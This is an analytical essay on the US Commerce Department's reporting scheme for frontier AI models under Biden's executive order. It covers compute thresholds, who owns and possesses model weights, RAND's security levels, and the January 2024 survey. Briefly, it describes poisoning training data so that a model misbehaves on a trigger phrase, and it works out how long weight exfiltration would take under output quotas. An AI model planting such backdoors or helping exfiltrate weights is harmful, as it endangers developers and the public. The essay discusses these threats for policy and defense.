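The order and the proposed rule both applied to model developers and owners of computing clusters, so a company that only bought, licensed or stored a copy of a model's weights did not have to report. The proposed rule covered anyone "coming into possession of a computing cluster" but had no equivalent for weights, which is odd because companies that did report had to say who possessed the weights.

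If a developer had given a hospital group a copy of its weights to run on 500 of the group's own chips, the group would have had no training run or large cluster to declare. Commerce would have learned of the copy only if the developer mentioned it. The same goes for a contractor that kept a backup or an investor that received the weights in a deal. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model would not have had to report either, unless the fine-tuning itself took more than 10^26 operations. A cloud company storing the weights might have had to report, but only because of the size of its cluster.

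This approach is defensible because a handful of developers already know, or should know, where their copies are, and asking them is simpler than searching for every holder. But it depends on the developer's records and offers no independent check. If the hospital group had also filed a report, BIS could have compared it with the developer's.

The proposed rule also limited the reporting duty to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations set up under US law (including their foreign branches), and individuals in the United States. Universities and nonprofits counted as companies, so an academic lab could have had to report if it had funded such a run. A Chinese developer training a model in China would not have had to report.

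Biden separately directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious cyberattacks. The interim test was 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. In a comment on the resulting proposal, Georgetown University's CSET recommended that BIS set and adjust a threshold for training computing and coordinate its customer checks with allies.

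### Whether computing power is the right test

Critics of the proposed rule argued that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor measure of its risk. Omaar (2024) made this argument for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, citing a July 2024 paper by Sara Hooker on the limits of computing thresholds. A model that took enormous computing might be harmless, while one that took much less might perform better and be more dangerous. Omaar wanted BIS to base its thresholds on performance, in line with draft guidelines from the government's AI Safety Institute that recommended judging risk by what a model can do.

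Later evidence supports part of this. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Developers can also train a small "student" model on a larger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI notes that existing measures of training compute miss this. The student's weights could then contain much of the larger model's ability without triggering a report.

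Performance thresholds have a serious problem too, because a company can measure a model's performance only once it has a model to test. The order asked about companies' plans and how they protected training from tampering, and a performance test would come too late for either. Performance also depends on how hard the tester tries, so a company that tested carelessly might conclude that it had nothing to report.

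Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable way to identify general-purpose models that deserve further scrutiny, since it correlates with both capabilities and risks. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supports using it "as an interim and evolving threshold". This seems right for a scheme that only requires companies to report information. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the company has to fill in some forms. Missing a dangerous model would be worse, which is an argument for setting the threshold low.

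The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, made much the same case to BIS. MIRI (2024) thought computing was the best measure available, though it accepted that the measure was imperfect, because fine-tuning, outside tools and longer "thinking" at the time of use can all make a model more capable without adding much to its training total. It also warned that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in October 2026 could do with about 4.4 × 10^24 operations what would have taken 10^26 when Biden signed the order.

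MIRI concluded that BIS might have to lower the threshold. Rahman and colleagues had suggested that thresholds may have to rise if regulators want to keep watching only the most advanced models. Both are right about their own goals. For reports on weights, the case for lowering the threshold is stronger, since a thief cares about what a model can do, not whether it is the largest of its year. But a much lower threshold would cover many models whose weights are already public. Of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues listed above 10^23 operations, 38 were free to download.

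A fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just under it, a concern Brookings reports about California's law. This was probably a minor problem for the federal scheme, because reporting costs little compared with a training run and few companies would have settled for a weaker model to avoid it. Companies could more easily have stayed under the threshold by counting training compute differently.

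The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, pointed out that developers calculated the computing used in training in different ways. It asked BIS for a common method, based on principles that members of the Frontier Model Forum, a group set up by leading AI developers, had agreed on after the January 2024 survey (SIIA, 2024). The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* treats computing as a useful stand-in for capability until direct measures mature, and suggests that it could be one of several triggers for testing a model directly. BIS had decided how to count a multiplication combined with an addition, but not whether to count the computing used for failed runs, for generating artificial training data, or for training the larger model behind a distilled one.

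## What developers had to say about who holds the weights and how they are guarded

A developer that was conducting or planning a training run above the threshold had to tell Commerce how it protected the model during training. The White House also required it to report who owned the weights, who possessed them, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. A developer could have answered the questions about weights briefly or at length.

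### Tampering and theft

The question about training concerned "integrity", which in computer security means that nobody has altered something without permission. For example, a contractor with no copy of the weights might slip doctored documents into the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears in its input. Copying the finished weights doesn't alter the model, and the developer may never notice the theft.

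Developers guard against tampering by checking their data and code and recording who changed what, and against theft by limiting who can read the weights and how much data can leave the machines that store them. The 2024 RAND report on securing weights covers only theft and other ways of obtaining a copy, not poisoned training data or the integrity of the model. It notes, however, that regularly comparing the software that guards the weights with a trusted master copy helps against both theft and tampering.

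Biden mentioned "sophisticated threats" only in the question about training. The question about weights doesn't specify a type of attacker, so a developer could describe its defenses against ordinary criminals and leave out foreign intelligence services, which worried officials most. In practice the two answers would overlap, because training software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, in case of a crash. An intruder who reaches the training machines may be able to copy a checkpoint as well as alter one.

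### Ownership and possession

Neither Biden's order nor BIS's Federal Register proposal defines ownership or possession, though the order defines 33 terms and the proposal defines 12.

Ownership of model weights depends on law and contracts. Companies generally treat unreleased weights as trade secrets, and whether copyright protects numbers produced by a training program is unsettled. When two companies pay for a training run, their contract decides what each may do with the weights. One may own them while the other has a permanent license to run, alter and sell them, which for most practical purposes is equivalent to ownership. A developer could truthfully name itself as the owner without mentioning the license.

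Naming the owner of the weights also doesn't reveal who influences that owner. RAND lists "organizational leverage" among the ways to steal weights. For instance, an investor might gain influence over a developer and then press for a collaboration that gives another institution access. RAND's measures for stopping state hackers therefore include vetting investors. Biden asked who owned the weights, not who owned the company, so a developer could have left out a foreign shareholder.

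Possession is harder to define because many people can hold the same file at once. The company that stores the file, the company with the decryption key and an employee who can copy the file each possess it in some sense. Lawyers also use the term "constructive possession" for the power to control something without physically holding it, so a developer could fairly say that it possesses weights stored on somebody else's machines.

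### A hypothetical developer

Suppose a US developer trains a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, so one full set of weights takes up 2 terabytes. The developer trains the model on machines belonging to a partner, a large cloud company, and keeps the final weights and ten checkpoints there. It stores two encrypted backups, one with the partner and one with a specialist storage firm. It serves the model to customers from three of the partner's data centers, one of them in Ireland. It also licenses the model to a second cloud company, which runs it for its own customers from two data centers.

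| Where the weights are | Sets of weights | Whose machines | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | 11 | The partner's | The developer's researchers, perhaps the partner's administrators |
| Backups | 2 | The partner's and the storage firm's | The developer, which has the keys |
| Data centers serving the developer's customers | 3 | The partner's | The developer's operations staff, perhaps the partner's administrators |
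| Licensed copies | 2 | The second cloud company's | The second cloud company's staff |

The developer probably owns all 18 sets. The partner and the storage firm sell it space and computing, and the second cloud company has bought only the right to run the model. Ownership is less clear for a version that the second cloud company fine-tunes, because that version starts from the developer's weights but contains new numbers. Who owns it would depend on the license.

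If possession is read narrowly, the developer would list itself and the second cloud company, which can read and run its copies without asking anyone. If it is read broadly, the developer would list four companies. The storage firm is the easiest to leave out, since an encrypted file is useless without the key. The case for including the partner is better, because the weights have to sit in the memory of the chips that run the model, usually in readable form. Encrypting the files on disk therefore doesn't hide them from whoever controls the machines. RAND recommends "confidential computing", in which the hardware shields data even while a program is using it, but in mid-2024 it considered the technology not yet ready for production.

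"We own the weights, and we and one licensee possess them" would be accurate on the narrow reading, but an official who read it would not learn that there is a copy in Ireland, or that the partner's administrators may be able to read 14 of the 18 sets. A full answer would give the location of every set, who runs the machines, who holds the keys, and the points at which the weights are readable. It would also cover whether the contracts let the licensee make more copies of the weights, move them abroad or fine-tune them, and whether the licensee must delete them when the license ends.

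A full answer would also count compressed versions. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight takes up only 4 bits. A 4-bit version of this model would fill 500 gigabytes, a quarter of the original size, and would be correspondingly easier to steal.

BIS might also have heard from the second cloud company, if its cluster was large enough to report. Under the proposed rule, BIS would have sent questions to anyone reporting a cluster, and it listed the weights of any dual-use foundation model among the topics that those questions "must address". In its introduction to the rule, however, BIS applied the weights question to cluster owners only to the extent that they also develop such models, so it is unclear whether the second cloud company would have had to describe its copies. The developer could have stopped reporting after seven quarters without a large run or cluster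 of its own, even with all 18 sets still on the disks.

### RAND's levels as a yardstick

Developers had no minimum level of protection to meet and only had to describe what they did. RAND's report can help judge how useful such a description would be. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers a system can probably stop.

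| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples of RAND's measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Encrypt the weights and log who opens them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keep weights only on servers and track copies across the network |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Keep weights in a few central locations and require several people to approve each new copy |
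| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolate the storage and shield the weights during use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Store weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. A developer at any level in the table could truthfully answer BIS's question with "We encrypt the weights and limit access to employees who need it," so an official would need numbers to tell the levels apart. At SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with capped output, at most 50 use the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 copy them. Some of its experts thought access had to be cut to the low tens of people, while others considered this unnecessary or infeasible.

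How well a cap on output protects the weights depends on its size. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. At that rate, one person would need 500 months, or almost 42 years, to smuggle out the 4-bit version of the hypothetical model. RAND's example of a limit on the number of such accounts is 50, and 50 people working together would need 10 months. A developer that reported only that it limited outgoing data could have this quota or one a thousand times larger, which would let one person finish in about two weeks.

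A useful description would also cover every setting in which the weights are used. RAND considered five: training, research, the developer's internal use, public access through an API, and a separate organization running the model independently, as the second cloud company does in the example. BIS asked about measures "taken to protect" the weights without specifying whose measures, so a developer could describe its own security and omit its licensee's. RAND warns that a thief can exploit an extra, less secure copy even if the system is otherwise well protected. At SL3, it expects a developer to confirm that any supplier with access to sensitive material has security that matches the developer's.

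The question in Biden's order also doesn't mention insiders, though the voluntary commitments of July 2023, three months earlier, specifically did. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but bribery, blackmail and planting a job candidate don't obviously fall under either physical security or cybersecurity. A developer could reasonably have listed background checks under cybersecurity, and many probably would have.

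BIS would have struggled to judge which models were secure enough for defense products if each company described its security in its own way. RAND had published its security levels by June 2024, three months before the proposed rule, so BIS could have asked each developer which of the listed measures it had adopted.

RAND cautions that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Still, a checklist covering the first three levels would have been more informative than an open-ended question. The proposed rule would have let BIS send one, because it allowed questions beyond the listed topics.

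Outsiders have had to guess how well the companies protect their weights. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, a co-leader of a task force on SL5 estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on parts of SL4, but noted that nobody had stated this publicly. If the estimate was right, most leading labs could not yet reliably stop a disgruntled employee, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

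In 2024 RAND considered SL5, the highest security level, impossible to achieve at the time. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people, including decision-makers at AI labs, chip suppliers and data center operators, are helping to develop a technical roadmap and a standard for it. In May 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They argue that AI developers need data center standards that are written for their work, can be updated, and slow researchers down as little as possible. A government that sent out a new questionnaire would therefore have a more detailed standard for SL5 than BIS had.

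### Models that anyone can download

Omaar, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, argued that the weights question suits closed models much better than open ones. In open-source projects it is often unclear who "owns" or "possesses" the model, because many people in different countries contribute informally. Requiring contributors to track ownership and security could discourage them from taking part. Omaar asked BIS to adjust the requirements for open models.

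This objection is weaker for models as large as the ones Biden had in mind, because a training run of that size is far beyond the means of an informal group of volunteers. Open-weight models near the frontier usually come from a named company, such as Meta (Llama 4) or DeepSeek (R1), which can say who owned the weights at release and under what license it released them.

Omaar is right that nobody can list who possesses an open-weight model, but the developer could have truthfully answered in one line that anyone may download it. Answering is probably less work for a company that publishes its weights than for one that has to keep track of secret copies.

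Such a company would still have had something to report about the time before release, because a thief who took the weights early could use them before the developer had finished its safety tests. Tampering is arguably a greater danger for an open model than for a closed one. If an intruder planted hidden behavior during training, the developer would pass it on to everyone who downloaded the model. The question about protecting the training process is therefore at least as important for open models.

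Omaar's objection would be strongest for a truly collaborative project, such as several universities and volunteers pooling their chips for one very large training run. BIS's definition of a company includes "any other organized group of persons", so the group would have had to report, but perhaps nobody could have answered for all its members. BIS could have let such a project name one member to report what it knew.

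Biden addressed whether developers should release weights at all in a separate part of the order. He told Commerce to consult the public, through NTIA, and report on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA published its request for comments in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February, with a deadline of 27 March. NTIA noted that open models could help small businesses and researchers, increase competition, and let outside experts examine the models more closely. In July 2024 it advised the government to monitor the risks of open models but not to restrict them for the time being, so a developer that told BIS its weights were public was reporting a lawful choice.

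### No duty to report a theft

Neither Biden nor BIS expressly asked developers to report stolen weights or break-ins. Coyle (2024), who writes a blog on chemical facility security, criticized this omission on the day BIS published its proposal. Coyle argued that even well-designed systems have flaws their makers missed, so a full security program also needs incident reports and a way for outside researchers to disclose the flaws they find. Coyle called the question about training the only cybersecurity reporting in the proposal, overlooking the question about weights, but the criticism applies to both questions.

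BIS had not defined "possession," so it was open to argument whether the word covered theft. If a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights, it arguably possesses them, and a developer that knows this but lists only its licensee has given a false answer. A company's lawyers could reply that "possession" means lawful possession. BIS could also have asked about thefts under its fourth topic, which included risks to national security.

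The answers would also have come late. If a developer discovered a theft on 16 April, the day after its first notice of the year was due, its next notice would not be due until 15 July, 90 days later. BIS would then send its questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. Officials might not hear of the theft for four months, during which the thief could run the model and remove its safeguards.

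RAND's SL2 measures include reporting severe breaches, even suspected ones, to law enforcement and other relevant parties. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up RAND study, examined seven American security regimes, including a Pentagon contract clause that covers both protecting sensitive defense information and reporting cyber incidents.

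An incident report can cover only the break-ins a company discovers. RAND notes that most of the advanced hacking groups that attack particular targets go undetected for years. It would therefore have been almost as useful to ask developers how they would notice a theft: what they log, who reads the logs, and what sets off an alarm.

### Taking the company's word

BIS also planned to rely on what developers told it, although section 705 allows inspections. Mitch and colleagues found good evidence that relying on self-reports doesn't work well. For years the US health department largely let hospitals, insurers and other organizations assess their own compliance with the federal rules on patient data. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organizations lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon at first let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019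 its auditors found that contractors did not consistently apply the required controls, and some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password. Many contractors now need an assessment by an independent third party.

The hospitals and defense contractors in these cases had fixed requirements to meet, which gave them a reason to claim that they met them. An AI developer had no such requirements, but it could have had other reasons to overstate its security, such as the hope of a defense contract or the fear of a leak. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI companies would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a compromised system, and that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. A developer under that pressure might describe a planned measure as a finished one.

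Honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem than lies. RAND warns that a company may have several copies of its weights that nobody is tracking, for instance because a researcher moved a set to another server for an experiment. A developer can't report a copy it doesn't know about, but an inspector who searched the network might find it.

Inspections would have been much more practical here than in health care, where the patient data rules cover more than a million organizations and the government at one point had only 60 investigators. With at most 15 companies, BIS could have visited each one once a year, though it would have needed people who knew how to test an AI data center's defenses.

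BIS could also have checked some answers without site visits. Biden had told Commerce to obtain "information, reports, or records", which is broad enough to include access logs, lists of copies and the results of outside security tests. RAND expects companies at SL2 or above to have had such a test. An official could have compared these records with the company's description and asked about anything that didn't match.

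Mitch and colleagues propose going much further. Under their strictest scheme, Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, which a body within Commerce would enforce. Officials would inspect companies in person and test their defenses by trying to break in, and companies would have to file incident reports and quarterly risk reports. Of these measures, BIS proposed only the quarterly reports. Mitch and colleagues expect this scheme to achieve the best security of the options they compare and to impose the heaviest burden on industry.

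## The January 2024 survey and what the government learned

BIS put the order's questions to AI developers once, in a compulsory survey issued on Friday 26 January 2024, the last working day before the order's 90-day deadline that Sunday. Officials later described in general terms what companies had told them about training plans, safety tests and computing clusters. In their main public statements, they did not mention who held the weights or how well companies guarded them.

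### Meeting the deadline

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo discussed the survey on the day BIS sent it, at a Hoover Institution event in Washington with former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and AI researcher Fei-Fei Li. The event was advertised as *A Conversation on the State of Scientific and Technological Innovation*. According to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, a trade news article that credits Wired, Raimondo said the survey required companies to tell her department "every time they train a new large language model" and to share their safety data.

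This overstated the scheme, because Biden wanted reports only on the largest models, and officials can't learn from a single survey about models that companies start training after answering it.

*White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a summary of the speech that the law firm Akin published the same day, lists "ownership of data being fed to the model" among the things companies would have to report. The order covers ownership of the weights, not of the data, and Akin seems to have mixed up the two. The Washington Examiner's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers* reported that Raimondo also mentioned the separate plan for cloud companies. That plan concerned foreign customers, whereas the survey was about American developers' own models.

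On Monday 29 January, Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, convened the White House AI Council to review progress. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every action due within 90 days. Commerce had done its part by sending a questionnaire just before the weekend, and answers were not expected by Monday. The announcement emphasized safety test results and also mentioned large computing clusters, but it didn't mention weights.

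Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, described the purpose more ambitiously. He said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies needed to meet that bar, according to the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management. Officials could not use the survey to enforce that bar, because section 705 gives them no power to delay a release. Comparing companies' results would also have been hard because, according to the magazine, they had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard.

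In a December 2024 interview published as CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan said of the order, "We did 100 percent of those deliverables on time". The survey met its deadline, but it didn't do everything Biden had asked for. Biden wanted companies to report "on an ongoing basis", and by September 2024 BIS was calling the January questionnaire a "pilot survey".

BIS's plans for the quarterly reports suggest that it had not been collecting updates in the meantime. It explained in the Federal Register that companies that had already submitted complete information would have had to report any changes "since the survey". So a developer that answered in early 2024 and decided that summer to train a much larger model probably had no duty to report this until BIS asked again.

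### The companies that received it

BIS has described the recipients but has not named them. It wrote in the Federal Register that the survey went to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. In May 2024, Assistant Secretary Thea Rozman Kendler, who ran the part of BIS responsible for the survey, described it slightly more broadly to a House subcommittee as a survey of "frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) developers and computing cluster providers" (Rozman-Kendler, 2024, *Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler*).

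The law firm Wilson Sonsini also mentioned computing providers, writing in mid-September in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that Commerce had collected initial responses from "major AI developers and compute providers". This fits the order, which required reports on large computing clusters as well as on models. It isn't clear whether BIS sent both groups the same form.

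OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft probably received the survey, since all five had made the voluntary commitments of July 2023 and were spending heavily on large models, but this is an informed guess. Elon Musk's company xAI was not among the 15 companies that made the commitments, but it went on to train the first model above the threshold in Epoch AI's data. If BIS overlooked xAI in January 2024, or decided that its plans were too small, the survey missed the developer of that model.

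BIS's estimate of zero to 15 companies doesn't show how many received the survey, which could have been more or fewer. The estimate counted companies that exceeded the thresholds in September, while the survey also went to companies that were only planning such a model.

The survey would have reached only companies that BIS had identified. Factories are easy to find, but a start-up with enough money to rent a large cluster might keep its plans secret for months, and BIS would need to hear of them from someone else before it could ask.

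At least some of the recipients replied. BIS referred in September to "companies that completed the survey". The trade association SIIA, whose members include AI developers, cited "our member companies' experience" in objecting that reporting took much longer than BIS had estimated. Nobody had yet filed a quarterly report, so that experience was most likely with the January survey. BIS also wrote of companies that had submitted "complete" information, so others may have sent partial answers. Neither BIS nor SIIA mentioned a refusal in these accounts.

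### Piecing together the questionnaire

A web search turns up no copy of the form, but a blank one may be on a federal website if BIS sent the survey under its standing approval for industry surveys. Federal agencies generally need approval from the White House budget office before they send a questionnaire to many people or companies, and BIS told readers of the proposed rule that they could look up earlier forms on that website. The blank form would show the wording of BIS's questions about weights without revealing any company's answers.

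The best evidence that BIS asked about weights is its statement in the Federal Register that the survey had collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)", the part of the order that includes the question about weights. Rozman-Kendler described the survey only in general terms. She told the subcommittee that Commerce had asked how companies were developing advanced models and what they were doing to keep them "safe and secure".

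Wilson Sonsini's more specific summary lists cybersecurity resources, physical protections, and controls on the ownership and possession of weights among the survey's topics. If this is accurate, BIS went a little further than Biden's order. Biden had asked who owned and possessed the weights, and a question about controls would also cover how a company decides who may have a copy. A question about cybersecurity resources could include the size of a company's security staff or budget, whereas the order covered only the measures the company had taken. BIS used a similar phrase in the Federal Register, writing that the government needed to know about companies' "cybersecurity resources and practices".

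SIIA's October 2024 comment is the most informative source on the safety questions. SIIA was commenting on the proposed rule, which only listed topics, and BIS planned to send the questions later. Yet SIIA criticized particular questions in "the survey". It was probably referring to the January form, though BIS could have shown companies a later draft.

The first of these questions concerned benchmarks, standard sets of test problems for comparing models. The survey collected a set of them to assess a model's general performance. SIIA warned that benchmarks are imperfect, that developers can game them, and that the field's preferred ones would probably change. It had a similar worry about the questions on tests for dangerous abilities. It said the science was at an early stage, so BIS should keep refining those questions until they described the right kinds of unwanted behavior.

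BIS also seems to have asked about outside evaluators. SIIA wanted the question to reflect their actual role, since they can help a company assess risks but usually can't judge whether a model is fit for release. This suggests that BIS asked something like whether an outside evaluator had approved the model.

Some developers have adopted frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on what they will do if a model turns out to have dangerous abilities. BIS may also have asked under what conditions a company would stop developing or releasing a model. SIIA thought it would often be better to ask whether the company had put the right safeguards in place. It also wanted companies to be able to explain that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product built around it. For example, a chatbot's developer might train the model to refuse certain requests and also run a separate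 filter on its answers.

SIIA mainly asked for "more open-ended, explanatory responses", so at least some questions on the form probably had boxes to tick, numbers to fill in or short fields. For the questions about weights, numbers would have been more useful than a general description, but it is unclear whether BIS asked for any. SIIA didn't criticize any question about weights, perhaps because companies found them easy to answer or preferred not to discuss them in a public comment.

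### Officials' accounts of the answers

In May 2024, more than three months after sending the survey, Commerce was still working on it. Rozman-Kendler listed it with three other unfinished projects, on the civil space industry, public health supplies, and the use of Chinese-made chips in critical supply chains. She described only future uses for the results. The data would "inform the development of safety and security standards for frontier AI models", which companies could adopt to work with more confidence.

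BIS gave a different purpose in September, when it argued that the government needed the information to make sure the defense industry could get reliable models. The two purposes are compatible, but standards for AI developers in general are further from the DPA's subject than the supply of military equipment is. Critics who thought Biden was using the act to regulate technology could have quoted Rozman-Kendler in support.

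BIS has published findings from confidential surveys before. Rozman-Kendler's example was an assessment of counterfeit electronics that the department released in 2010, after fake parts had caused a growing number of failures in military systems. It identified weaknesses in how the government and industry bought and tested components. Senate hearings followed, and Congress changed the law on federal purchasing of electronics. A similar report on AI could have described common weaknesses in how developers protect their weights without naming anyone.

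Members of Congress had opportunities to ask for such findings. Representative Jay Obernolte questioned Raimondo about the AI reports at a budget hearing in June 2024. In the exchange reproduced in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), he asked why a wartime law was the right authority for the reports but did not ask what they contained. Raimondo replied that AI, chips and drones now mattered to defense as well as "tanks and missiles".

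A month later Rozman Kendler told the Senate Banking Committee that the DPA let BIS send industry "highly confidential and bespoke surveys" that informed its use of export controls (*Advancing National Security Through Export Controls*, 2026). Her opening and written statements covered AI chips at length but not the AI survey.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no results from its pilot survey when it announced the proposed rule on 9 September 2024, in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said the new reports "would help us understand the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems". He did not say what the pilot had taught his staff, though that would have been a good argument for making it permanent.

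The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), published at the end of October, gave the fullest public account. Companies had notified the department of their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. The department mentioned weights only when describing NTIA's report on models that anyone can download.

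| Subject | Evidence that BIS asked | Commerce's account of the answers, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for training | The order | Companies reported them |
| Protection of the training process | The order | No mention |
| Ownership and possession of weights | The order; Wilson Sonsini | No mention |
| Protection of weights | The order; Wilson Sonsini | No mention |
| Red-team results | The order | Companies reported them |
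| Large computing clusters | The order; Rozman-Kendler | Companies reported them |
| Benchmarks, outside evaluators, pausing | SIIA | No mention |

Commerce gave little detail even on the three subjects it mentioned. It didn't say how many companies replied, how many models they were planning, or what any of their tests found. Outsiders can tell that companies gave the government information, but not whether officials learned anything they couldn't have found in the companies' own publications.

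### Why the weights are missing

The companies may have had no weights to report, since BIS believed that virtually no model in use exceeded the threshold, but this doesn't fit well with the rest of Commerce's account. Any red-team results that developers sent in must have come from finished or partly trained models, which have weights. Developers may have reported tests on smaller models and assumed that the question about weights covered only models above the threshold, but then they would have interpreted the same definition in two ways.

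Secrecy doesn't fully explain the omission either. The law restricts publication of what companies told BIS, but Commerce still revealed that they had reported on tests, plans and clusters. It could have added the protection of model weights to that list without disclosing anything about a particular company. Summarizing the answers would have been riskier. BIS could report that a tenth of 500 manufacturers lack some safeguard without exposing any of them, but a similar statistic about a handful of AI developers would practically identify the company concerned and might tell a thief where to look.

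The most likely explanation is that officials didn't think the public cared about weights. The White House left them out on 29 January, three days after BIS sent the survey, when it was unlikely to have any answers to hide. Commerce described the reporting in nearly the same words in October, including the phrase "vital information", so its staff may have just updated the old text.

The omission is therefore poor evidence of what the companies answered. It doesn't show that they refused to say who held their weights, or that their security was weak or strong. But the administration never took public credit for knowing where the most valuable copies were, even in a statement listing its achievements. The claim that the survey gave the government a reliable picture of who held the weights rests on the questions, not on any public evidence of the answers.

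Former officials could have filled some of the gap after leaving office, although the law limits what they may reveal about companies' answers. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, who advised Commerce on critical technology under Biden, criticizing the Trump administration's handling of advanced models in June 2026. Khan said there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts" because officials had been dismissive of the risks. He didn't mention the survey in the quoted remarks. By then the survey's answers were about two years old, and newer models had replaced the ones the companies had described.

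Buchanan had a particularly good opportunity to defend the survey when he gave his interview in December 2024, still in office and six weeks before Trump's inauguration. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS asked him which parts of the order had to continue. Buchanan talked about safe systems, skilled staff, infrastructure and competition with China, but never mentioned the survey or its results. He did say that the government had "very little control" over what companies released. He also stressed how little regulation the administration had imposed, which may be why he didn't mention a compulsory questionnaire backed by criminal penalties.

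### The AI Safety Institute's testing agreements

Buchanan preferred to talk about a voluntary arrangement. On 29 August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share new models with the US AI Safety Institute before release so its staff could test them (GZERO Media, 2024). The institute was part of NIST, so the Commerce Department now had two channels for learning about the leading developers' models.

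Buchanan described the institute as "totally non-regulatory" and the agreements as voluntary. Developers had practical reasons to sign. According to him, company employees said they lacked expertise in areas such as the overlap between AI and biology, and were grateful for help from specialists in the Energy and Defense departments. By the end of October, Commerce reported that the institute had finished testing one new model, and Buchanan said in December that it had also tested a recently released OpenAI system.

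With the survey, officials had to trust each company's description of its own tests. Under the agreements, the institute's staff could try the models themselves and notice abilities that the developer had missed. They also saw new models as companies finished them, whereas the survey covered what companies were doing and planning in early 2024.

But testing a model doesn't show who has copies of it. Evaluators can send requests through an interface without learning that a contractor keeps a backup, or that 200 employees can download the file. If they found that a model was very good at discovering software vulnerabilities, they could learn how much damage a thief could do with the weights. To judge how likely a theft was, they would have needed the kind of information BIS had requested in January.

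The two channels would therefore have been more useful together. If the institute had found that a model was dangerous, an official could have checked how its developer protected the weights and asked for better security before release. Rozman-Kendler had said that the survey would inform safety and security standards, and NIST was the natural agency to write them, so some of the answers may have reached the institute, though Commerce didn't say whether they did.

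## The proposed rule for quarterly reports

In September 2024 BIS proposed turning its one-off survey into a quarterly reporting requirement, under a new section 702.7 of its regulations on industry surveys. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, points out that under the existing regulations nobody has to report anything until BIS sends a survey. Section 702.7 would have required companies to report without being asked, so even a start-up unknown to BIS would have broken the rule by failing to report a large enough training run.

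### From a notice to an answer

A company would have had to notify BIS if it was training a model or obtaining a computing cluster above the thresholds (an "applicable activity"), or planned to do so within six months. Notices would have been due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, and each would have had to list the company's plans for the following six months. BIS would therefore usually have had three to six months' warning of a training run that a company had planned well in advance.

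Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) suggests that the notice itself could be fairly general, since BIS prescribed no format for it. BIS would then send questions asking for more detail, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. The company would have 14 days to resubmit an incomplete notice or answer, and BIS could keep returning it until it was complete. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company would have seven days to respond and could request an extension, which BIS offered only at this stage.

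BIS set itself no deadline for sending its questions. If it had taken two months after the April notice to send them, the answers would have been due on 15 July, the same day as the next notice.

Winston & Strawn was also worried that BIS's definition of "knowledge" might leave companies with a heavy burden to warn the government of their plans. The definition, taken from BIS's export regulations, covers being aware that something is highly probable as well as knowing it for certain. But the word doesn't appear anywhere else in the section, so it is hard to see what effect the definition would have had.

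### One company's calendar

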